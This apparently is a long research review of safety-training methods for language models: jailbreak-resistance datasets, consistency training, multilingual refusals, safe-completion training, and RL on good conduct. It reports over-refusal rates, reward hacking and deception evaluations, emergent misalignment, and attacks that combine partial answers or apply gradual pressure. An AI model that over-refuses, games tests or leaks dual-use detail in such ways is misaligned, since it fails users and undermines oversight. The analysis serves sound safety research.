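The more obvious approach is to put disguised requests into the training data and hope the model learns to resist other disguises too. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos et al., 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose called Egida. It combines 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics with 20 attack styles from earlier work, for a total of almost 62,000 prompts.

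They trained four Llama and Qwen models with DPO, pairing each model's own harmful answers with safe ones from other models. They set aside nine attack styles and three broad subjects (health, non-violent crime, and illegal weapons and substances) for testing.

Attack success on the held-out tests fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. For three of the four models, most of the drop came from the first 2,000 examples. Training on the full set cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones, which any developer of an open model could afford.

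The training and test data overlapped somewhat on weapons. Bioweapons belonged to a topic reserved for testing, but bioterrorism belonged to violent crime, which was in the training data. One of the held-out attack styles also came from the same family as two of the training styles. The result is good evidence that refusal transfers to new combinations of topic and disguise, but weaker evidence that it transfers to an unfamiliar kind of danger.

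Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested whether more varied training data makes models safer, as it should if mismatched generalisation is the problem. They varied the number of attack styles from one to twelve and the number of topics from one to six. Variety helped in some cases but not significantly. The amount of data had a larger effect, and the model family mattered even more. After training on 1,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, a model nine times its size.

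The safest model, Llama-3.1-70B, also over-refused the most. After about 4,000 training examples, it refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the other three models' refusals stayed fairly stable. In a further experiment with 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of such prompts, and 70% of a harder set. Qwen-2.5-72B hardly changed even with 100,000 examples. The training data contained only harmful requests, unlike Guo and colleagues' training tasks, so nothing in it discouraged a model from refusing everything.

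Multiple-choice scores barely changed with the original dataset, but Llama-3.1-70B's score on open-ended questions fell sharply. That score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, so the model may have known as much as before but refused to answer or phrased its answers differently.

### Giving disguised requests the same answer as plain ones

Consistency training uses the refusals that a model already gives. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, took 100 harmful requests and a disguised version of each. They made two copies of a model, froze one and trained the other. The copy in training sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The frozen copy sees the plain request and scores each token of that answer by how likely it would have been to write it. The score for each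 token is

δ = log(probability from the copy in training, given the disguised request) − log(probability from the frozen copy, given the plain request).

Suppose the copy in training gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and starts its answer with it. The frozen copy, given the plain request, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001. Then δ is log 500, or about 6.2, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. If the answer starts with a refusal to which both copies give the same probability, δ is zero and nothing needs to change. The average of δ over the model's own answers is a KL divergence with the model in training as P, the version that Lambert links to smaller side effects.

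The team compared this with supervised fine-tuning on stored refusals, which trains the model to answer a disguised request with the refusal it gave earlier to the plain one. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. For a harder test, Han and colleagues trained an attacker against each model separately and allowed it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new harmful requests. In the table, instruction following is the share of prompts where a program found that the answer met every constraint, such as a required length.

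| Model and training | Attack success | Instruction following | Science exam | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 95% | 84.3% | 40.9% | 89.2% |
| Stored refusals | 16.9% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 87.6% |
| Consistency on its own answers | 0.0% | 68.4% | 43.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 84.1% | 57.1% | 80.8% |
| Stored refusals | 12.0% | 76.9% | 16.7% | 57.4% |
| Consistency on its own answers | 1.2% | 76.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% |
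| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94% | 74.1% | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| Stored refusals | 0.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Consistency on its own answers | 0.0% | 62.1% | 57.6% | 88.4% |

Training on 100 pairs cut attack success from 94% or more to about 1% or less in all three models. For stored refusals on the Qwen models, the paper's text gives lower figures than its table, about 12% and 4%, which would narrow the gap between the methods but not close it. The new requests were similar in style to the training ones, mostly role-play and invented scenarios. The test therefore shows that the resistance extends to new harmful requests and to an attacker who adapts, but it doesn't show whether it extends to other disguises, such as encoded text.

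Instruction following fell by 8 to 16 points in every model after consistency training. Qwen3-8B also lost 19 points on the science exam and almost 22 in mathematics. These losses are hard to reconcile with the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. The results are one of the clearest cases of training for jailbreak resistance reducing instruction following, although no model received the same amount of unrelated training for comparison.

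Training on stored refusals did far more damage to gpt-oss-20b. Its attack success rate was 0%, but this means little because the model could solve only 6.8% of the mathematics problems. Han and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to whether the model trains on its own answers, but the learning rate is another possible cause. It was ten times higher with stored refusals in the jailbreak experiments, and high learning rates had already damaged models in the fine-tuning studies by Kim and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues.

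The larger gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. Han and colleagues say that gpt-oss-20b over-refused much more after training on stored refusals, but they give no figures for either method after jailbreak training. All 100 training pairs were harmful, so a model that learned to refuse every request set in a film or a novel would score perfectly on them.

### Trick questions

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) suspected that models fall for jailbreaks because they respond to the surface of a request without examining its purpose. A model may make a similar mistake when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It may recommend walking because it associates short distances with walking, even though the car has to get there too.

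The Huawei team trained three open reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd questions. As in consistency training, a frozen copy of the model scored the answers of the copy being trained. The frozen copy also saw a note explaining the trick. The training did not reward refusals.

They then tested four versions of each model: the original, one trained on trick questions, one trained on safety data (2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones), and one trained on the trick questions and then the safety data. Each cell below gives the share of WildJailbreak requests that got an unsafe or questionable answer, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused.

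| Model | Original | Trick questions | Safety data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83%, 4.8% | 72%, 4.4% | 83%, 7.6% | 73%, 8.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82%, 4.0% | 64%, 2.0% | 74%, 7.0% | 53%, 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77%, 4.0% | 47%, 2.0% | 65%, 6.0% | 41%, 8.0% |

On WildJailbreak, trick questions improved jailbreak resistance more than safety data did and slightly reduced over-refusal, as better judgement should. But this was the most favourable of the three tests for trick questions. On the other two, safety data alone did at least as well. Across the three tests and three models, trick questions lowered the rate of unsafe answers in eight of nine cases, by an average of 9 points.

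When safety training followed, the models that had seen trick questions did better in all nine cases, by an average of 12 points. They also refused 0.8 to 2 points more of the harmless prompts than models with safety training alone. That is only two to five extra refusals on a test of 250 prompts, but refusals rose for all three models.

After training on the trick questions, the models' average scores on five reasoning and coding tests changed by less than two points, but two models lost 5 and 7 points on one coding test. The team didn't report an instruction-following score.

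Several limitations make this result less certain. The team trained each version only once. The WildJailbreak scores are consistent with a test of 100 requests. At that size, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about six points, so the DeepSeek model's 11-point gain could partly be luck. The team also didn't train a version the same way on ordinary questions, so the training method itself may explain some of the gain. Finally, Wang, Xu and colleagues classed 681 of the trick questions, or 0.95%, as related to safety and did not test what happens without those questions. Even that small share could matter, because Guo, Chen and colleagues restored a model's lost refusals with ten safety examples.

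The models' written reasoning gives some support to the idea that the problem is elicitation. Another model read the reasoning that followed disguised harmful requests, without knowing which version had produced it. After safety training, the models worked out what the user was really asking for about equally often, whether or not they had seen trick questions. But in the models that had seen trick questions, a safety rule stopped the answer before any harmful planning 14 to 16 percentage points more often. The other models had often understood the request and answered it anyway.

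The trick questions helped less when combined with a stronger safety method, which trains models to check the safety of answers and then applies reinforcement learning. Starting from the trick-question model lowered the average rate of unsafe answers only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and it made two of the nine results worse. Over-refusal fell by about a point, so the trick questions don't inevitably cause the extra refusals seen after ordinary safety training. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Paradox* that improving models' judgement of what is harmful made them more vulnerable to one kind of attack.

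### Other languages

A harmful request can be unfamiliar to a model because of its language, even if it is not disguised. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests in English, compared with 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian.

To find out how far refusals carry over between languages, they started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour. This avoids the problem of scores with no room to improve. They then trained the models with DPO on RefusEU, their dataset of harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers in 12 European languages. These are the attack success rates for the 70B model:

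| Training data | English | Slovak | Slovenian | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 81.1% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 67.9% |
| English only | 0.1% | 13.5% | 19.8% | 5.1% |
| Six widely spoken languages | 0.4% | 5.8% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and a model that answers a fifth of harmful requests in Slovenian is not secure. But most of the effect carried over, since English-only training removed nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks in Slovenian and over 90% on average. The other datasets were also larger, and the one covering all the languages had 12 times as many examples as the English set. Without a run on an equally large English set, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from language and how much from the amount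 of data.

The 8B model, by contrast, resisted attacks better after English-only training (2.5% average attack success) than after training in all 12 languages (3.5%). English training even protected it better in Latvian than Latvian training did (6.2% against 8.1%). The model trained in Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. However, the English-trained model often stopped answering in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

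These experiments probably overstate how well refusals carry over to a new language, because the original Llama models already refused to some extent in all 12 languages. English training may have revived those refusals instead of creating new ones. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) also reports evidence from models' internals that the link between languages is uneven, with weaker protection in the languages that have the least training data.

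Training a model on refusals in more languages does not always help either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often, by up to 16.6 percentage points, against every model trained on a stronger model's refusals in several languages. Removing the more nuanced refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced this increase and sometimes reversed it, but the models still got worse at mathematics.

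In the RefusEU experiments, average scores on a multilingual general-knowledge exam fell by less than half a point under every training mix. The main results include no measure of over-refusal, so some of the models may simply have become more cautious. The main results also combine 14 categories of harm, one of which covers indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical ones, with 100 test requests in each language. The rate for that category could be much higher or lower than the 19.8% average for Slovenian.

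## Safe-completion training on dual-use biology and chemistry questions

Most of the experiments so far divide requests into harmful ones, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Many dual-use questions in biology and chemistry fit neither group. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety training to deal with such questions. It trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, rather than only to decide whether to refuse.

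### The fireworks question

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's summary of the method, introduces the problem with the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A model that must either comply or refuse has to guess the user's purpose, and it can end up giving full instructions to a bomb-maker or no help to someone trying to fix a display.

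*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two wordings of a detailed question put to o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Both asked for the same electrical specifications for igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when it began by asking how to light the material. The refusal protected very little, since the user could get the same information by rewording the question.

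Judging prompts more accurately can only partly fix this, since an engineer and a bomb-maker may type the same words. But a model can also vary how much detail it gives.

### How the training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series models. As in that method, the supervised stage uses reasoning and answers that a model wrote with access to the safety specification. A second model filters out the unsafe answers before training.

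In deliberative alignment, the model had to decide whether to comply or refuse. Here it chooses between three kinds of response:

- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright.
- A refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model is declining and offers constructive alternatives.

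The larger change comes in the reinforcement learning stage. For each response i, one reward model gives a safety score sᵢ and another gives a helpfulness score hᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ.

A response that fully complies with the policy has sᵢ = 1, a severe or definite violation has sᵢ = 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's underlying goals with safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

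Refusal training rewards the model for correctly choosing whether to answer or refuse a prompt. The table compares the two approaches on the fireworks question, using invented scores and a simple refusal reward of 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the wrong one.

| Response | h | s | Safe-completion reward | Refusal reward if the prompt counts as harmful | Refusal reward if it counts as harmless |
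|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| No specifications, but directions to safety standards and manufacturers' data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The refusal reward favours full specifications if the developer classified the prompt as harmless. If the developer classified it as harmful, a curt refusal gets the same reward as a useful one. The safe-completion reward favours the third response in both cases. GPT-5 gave this kind of response, declining to give the specifications, pointing to standards and licensed professionals, and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

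Because safe-completion training grades violations by severity, a model that wrongly decides to comply still gets a higher reward for leaving out the most dangerous details. Refusal training gives it no incentive to leave anything out.

Multiplying the two scores is less strict than the goal Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy. Suppose one detail too many raises a response's helpfulness score h from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers its safety score s from 1 to 0.8. Its reward is then 0.64, slightly more than the 0.6 for the fully compliant response. A minor violation increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. The safety score therefore has to fall steeply wherever a small detail could do great harm, as in weapons work.

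OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such requests. Under the new one, the test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model may, for example, give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use. Stated intent still counts. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

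### The controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models in a similar way to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The models had the same architecture, pre-training data, amount of safety training and other post-training. This comparison is better controlled than those in most of the studies in earlier sections, although some of the difference between the models may come from the new policy rather than the new reward.

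The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with four responses to each. About two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, including biological risks and cybersecurity, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content and sensitive information. A model sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious, and tended to put doubtful cases in the malicious group. Another grader marked each response as safe or unsafe under the policy. Safe responses also received a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.

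Yuan and colleagues ran the same test on o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The table gives the change from the refusal-trained model to the safe-completion model in each pair.

| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: safety | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
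| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 points | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point out of 4 | Gain of 10 points | Gain |

In the controlled pair, safety and helpfulness clearly rose together only on dual-use prompts. On benign and malicious prompts, helpfulness rose while safety stayed about the same, except that safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, a category that includes biological and chemical weapons. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably of low severity. A small loss isn't surprising, because a model that tries to say something useful in reply to a malicious request has more opportunities to say too much than one that only apologises.

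The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scoring scale. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points without answering more of the request. The average also excludes unsafe responses, so the two models are scored on different sets of responses. If the refusal-trained model's most detailed answers were also its unsafe ones, excluding them would lower its average.

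A grader that couldn't see OpenAI's policy rated the harm in each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high, taking into account how likely the harm was. The safe-completion model's failures were less severe for all three kinds of intent. The shift towards lower severity also appeared when Yuan and colleagues counted harm as a share of all responses, so extra mild failures on top of the same serious ones are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

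Human reviewers reached similar conclusions in a separate evaluation of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which or seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. They also usually preferred the safe-completion response when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

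The human ratings matter because the reviewers weren't working from the policy that shaped both the training and the automatic safety grades. But OpenAI chose them for their record on general knowledge work rather than expertise in biology or chemistry. They could judge whether a response seemed dangerous, but might not notice when a technical detail would solve a difficult problem for an attacker.

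### From o3 to GPT-5

The improvements from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking were larger, and safety did not fall in any category. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, compared with 85% for o3, and found its response more helpful in 56% of comparisons, against 32% for o3. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completion training works especially well with stronger models, but a stronger model may also have handled ambiguous requests better after either kind of training.

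OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, reports more mixed results for the faster, non-reasoning version. Compared with GPT-4o, it was significantly safer on violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training. It was significantly less safe on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, though a manual review found that the sexual content failures were of low severity. It also did worse on tests of the instruction hierarchy. The models differ in many other ways, so these losses can't be attributed to safe-completion training, but they show that better handling of ambiguous requests doesn't guarantee better results on other safety properties.

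The same report contains little evidence that the method improves jailbreak resistance. When testers wrapped prompts about non-violent crime in known jailbreaks, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and o3 98.5%. The faster model scored 93.4% and GPT-4o 93.7%. The reasoning models had almost no room to improve on this test, and it didn't include an attacker who adapted to each model.

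### Results on biological risk

Biology was the main reason to expect safe-completion training to help, because most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. Yuan and colleagues tested both pairs of models on 620 prompts whose fully detailed answers could greatly help someone cause biological harm. The set also included harmless prompts that only looked related, to measure over-refusal.

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale and equally safe. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more useful on sensitive biology questions without a measurable loss of safety. Safety on biology improved only in the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, so the controlled pair doesn't show that safe-completion training makes a model safer there.

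In the second comparison, 42.7% of the o3 responses that graders marked as unsafe were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). These are percentages of the unsafe responses, not of all responses.

Even if a model had answered all 620 prompts safely, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be almost 0.5%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated safeguards beyond safe-completion training, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

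### DualChem

Safe-completion training depends on graders and models recognising which details are dangerous. Later evidence from chemistry suggests that models are not good at this. DualChem is a benchmark from the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. It contains 600 questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level experts reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. They are meant to sound like questions from a working chemist, so they include no openly harmful requests or jailbreaks.

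Scale AI tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one, though a correct written answer does not show that someone could do the laboratory work. In a separate study of computer-based dual-use biology tasks, Scale AI and its partners found that non-experts with AI help outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks, and refusals did not seem to hinder the non-experts much.

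DualChem also tested whether models identified the dual-use risk. They often identified a question as potentially dual-use but usually gave a substantive answer anyway. Across the models, identifying the risk was only weakly associated with refusing. The models' ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

The models rated risk poorly. Separately, even when they noticed a risk, it had little influence on whether they refused. Refusal on these questions therefore seems poorly described as a cut-off on estimated harm. A developer could improve a model's risk estimates and see little change in its refusals.

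The result also makes refusal rates a poor measure of safety on dual-use questions, since a model could refuse often but refuse the wrong questions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes this problem in tests of 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology involved, so a model could refuse a routine task with suspicious keywords but miss a hidden hazard. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, neither Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 nor DeepSeek V4 Flash distinguished well between safe and dangerous requests. Muse Spark refused almost everything, including harmless chemistry, while DeepSeek refused almost nothing.

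A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure either. Since every DualChem question has a legitimate use, answering many of them may be right, especially if the model leaves out the parts that matter most for misuse. Sehwag concludes that refusal-based safety mechanisms may not be enough for complex dual-use cases. That supports OpenAI's diagnosis of the problem, but DualChem didn't compare training methods, so it doesn't show that safe completions solve it.

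### Can a partial answer give too much away?

One objection to safe completions is that, unlike refusals, they may give an attacker useful information. Even a high-level answer might reveal which approach works or where a defence is weak. Partial help is already common. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models tended to help with dual-use protein-design questions while adding warnings and caveats.

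In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how safe partial answers are. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. The topics ranged from fraud to hazardous chemicals and biological agents. They gave the prompts to 20 models and sorted the responses to the dual-use versions by type, leaving out outright refusals because they were too rare.

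| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without a procedure can still describe useful mechanisms, weak points or strategies. In line with this, models were less consistently safe when a prompt asked for an explanation or troubleshooting help than when it asked for a plan. Consistency was especially low for hazardous chemicals and biological agents, even though answers there were relatively useful.

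Making an answer more general may still reduce its risk, despite these figures. The models may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests, where direct answers would have been even more harmful. The harm ratings also came from a language model. On dual-use responses, they differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the human raters were computer science students rather than experts in the subjects.

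Still, the results suggest that the three response types in OpenAI's supervised stage are not equally safe. The high-level answer is the most likely to leak dangerous information, while redirecting the user to a safer task has a better record. The reward could in principle steer a model towards redirection, since it scores the answer's content and should give a low safety score to a high-level answer that reveals something dangerous. But this works only if the reward model detects the leak, and DualChem suggests that models often rate the severity of chemical risks incorrectly.

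Small changes in wording can also still determine whether a model responds safely. On average, the models in OpenSafeIntent responded safely to all five wordings of a dual-use request in only 53% of cases. In 21%, all five responses were unsafe, and in 25% the outcome depended on the wording, as it had with o3 and the fireworks question. Most of these models came from companies other than OpenAI, so the averages are not a test of safe-completion training.

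The results for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, are more relevant. It had the highest score of the 20 models for answers that were both safe and helpful, but it still gave some unsafe ones. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had failed on, without its earlier responses, and asked whether the right approach was an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal for prompts it had originally answered with unsafe detail. As in DualChem, recognising the risk did not ensure that the model acted on it.

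An attacker can also combine information from several answers that are each safe on their own. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that even models that resist jailbreaks can be misused this way, and that tests that evaluate one response at a time don't detect it. Giving safe completions instead of refusals could make the problem worse, because the attacker gets more partial answers to combine.

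Yuan and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They acknowledge that attackers often start with a legitimate-sounding pretext, such as coursework, and gradually push the model from general discussion towards specifics. But they point out that safe-completion training penalises actionable detail in proportion to its severity, however innocent the request appears. That should help against gradual pressure, because the response that finally contains the dangerous detail would still get a low reward. The system card offers some support, since GPT-5 Thinking was generally as safe as o3 or safer on a set of difficult multi-turn conversations.

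The reply doesn't cover information that is dangerous only in combination. The reward scores each final response separately, so responses that each comply with the policy lose no reward. An attacker can also spread the questions over separate conversations, where neither the model nor its grader can see the earlier answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* describes a defence that limits total leakage by withholding some answers at random, more often when an answer is likely to reveal more, but this would also withhold answers from legitimate researchers.

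## Reinforcement learning on general good conduct

Safe-completion training rewards a model for handling sensitive requests well. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a broader range of behaviour, including honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, in conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. They then tested whether the model also behaved better in situations not covered in training. If it did, that would support the idea that safety properties reinforce each other through a general disposition to behave well.

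### The opposite effect

The idea came from evidence that training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security holes, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, distinguish this effect, called emergent misalignment, from a loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice to someone who asked for something else. The apparent purpose of the training examples also matters. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent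 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). One explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters, or personas, in pre-training and that the insecure code strengthens a malicious one; Jagadeesh and colleagues set out to strengthen a good one.

### What the model practised

A language model wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received one of 15 traits and one of 12 subject areas, and had to invent a realistic situation that neither simple helpfulness nor a flat refusal would resolve. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the reply.

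In one example, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. A good reply retracts the claim and offers only evidence the user can check. In another, a manager has a visit in 50 minutes and wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter, which would require new firmware. A good reply avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and explains how to undo any smaller update.

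The trained model differed from its compute-matched baseline in 5% of its training data, which consisted of these conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

### Gains in other subjects

The trained model's results on 53 outside evaluations are more informative. It improved on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved on tests of deception, flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the code). The paper doesn't list all 53 evaluations or name the nine without gains. This omission is important because a loss on a jailbreak test would matter more here than a gain on a flattery test.

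In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. These are four of the results, with higher scores better:

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
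| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last gain could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but the other three were significant. Medical conversations are unlikely to have taught the model anything specific about cheating on code.

The model trained on every subject beat the baseline on nine of ten health and mental-health evaluations. The model trained without health or science conversations gained about as much on health evaluations.

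To find out whether the conversations or the rewards caused these gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits had improved on seven. So practice at following instructions did not by itself improve conduct. Zheng and colleagues did get jailbreak resistance from such practice, but with a safety policy in the system message.

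A model might also behave better only when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT-style use, and the trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Recognising tests could explain part of that difference, although the model may have had less room to improve on the realistic evaluations.

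### Better judgement or more caution?

The trained model refused more often than the baseline, both on the alignment evaluations (23.9% compared with 13.2%) and in everyday chat (2.7% compared with 1.5%).

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on only those prompts that both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 measured the same traits the model had trained on. The average gain was 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13, which varied a great deal:

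| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained | Gain when both answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
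| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

On the coding tasks, the trained model refused less and cheated less, so more frequent refusal can't explain the gain. On the last two evaluations, it did no better than the baseline when it answered, and any overall improvement probably came from refusing more. Comparing only answered prompts may understate the benefit, though, because it leaves out every prompt the trained model refused, and the baseline may have handled those worst. Refusing to take part in a deception can also be the right response.

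### Jailbreaks and weapons

The paper gives no clear evidence on whether this training improves jailbreak resistance or refusal of requests about weapons. It reports a gain on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out openly harmful tasks, but both models scored about 0.95 or higher, leaving little room to improve. It also reports a gain on PropensityBench, which tests whether agents under pressure choose dangerous tools. Some PropensityBench scenarios involve biological and chemical hazards, but the paper gives no separate result for them. The paper mentions StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, only in a separate comparison of released models.

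Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect a small effect on weapons requests. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. For each, they calculated how much of the available room for deterioration the training used up:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Averaged over the datasets, the shift in deception reached 0.641 in the worst-affected model, while the shift in help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons never exceeded 0.176. General training may improve honesty more than weapons refusals, but this is only a guess. It assumes that good conduct spreads in the same way as bad conduct, which may not be true.

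Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, provide more direct evidence from a small model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, and more than 90% of the resulting model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies of that model on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. For some copies, the safety examples covered many categories, while for others they covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

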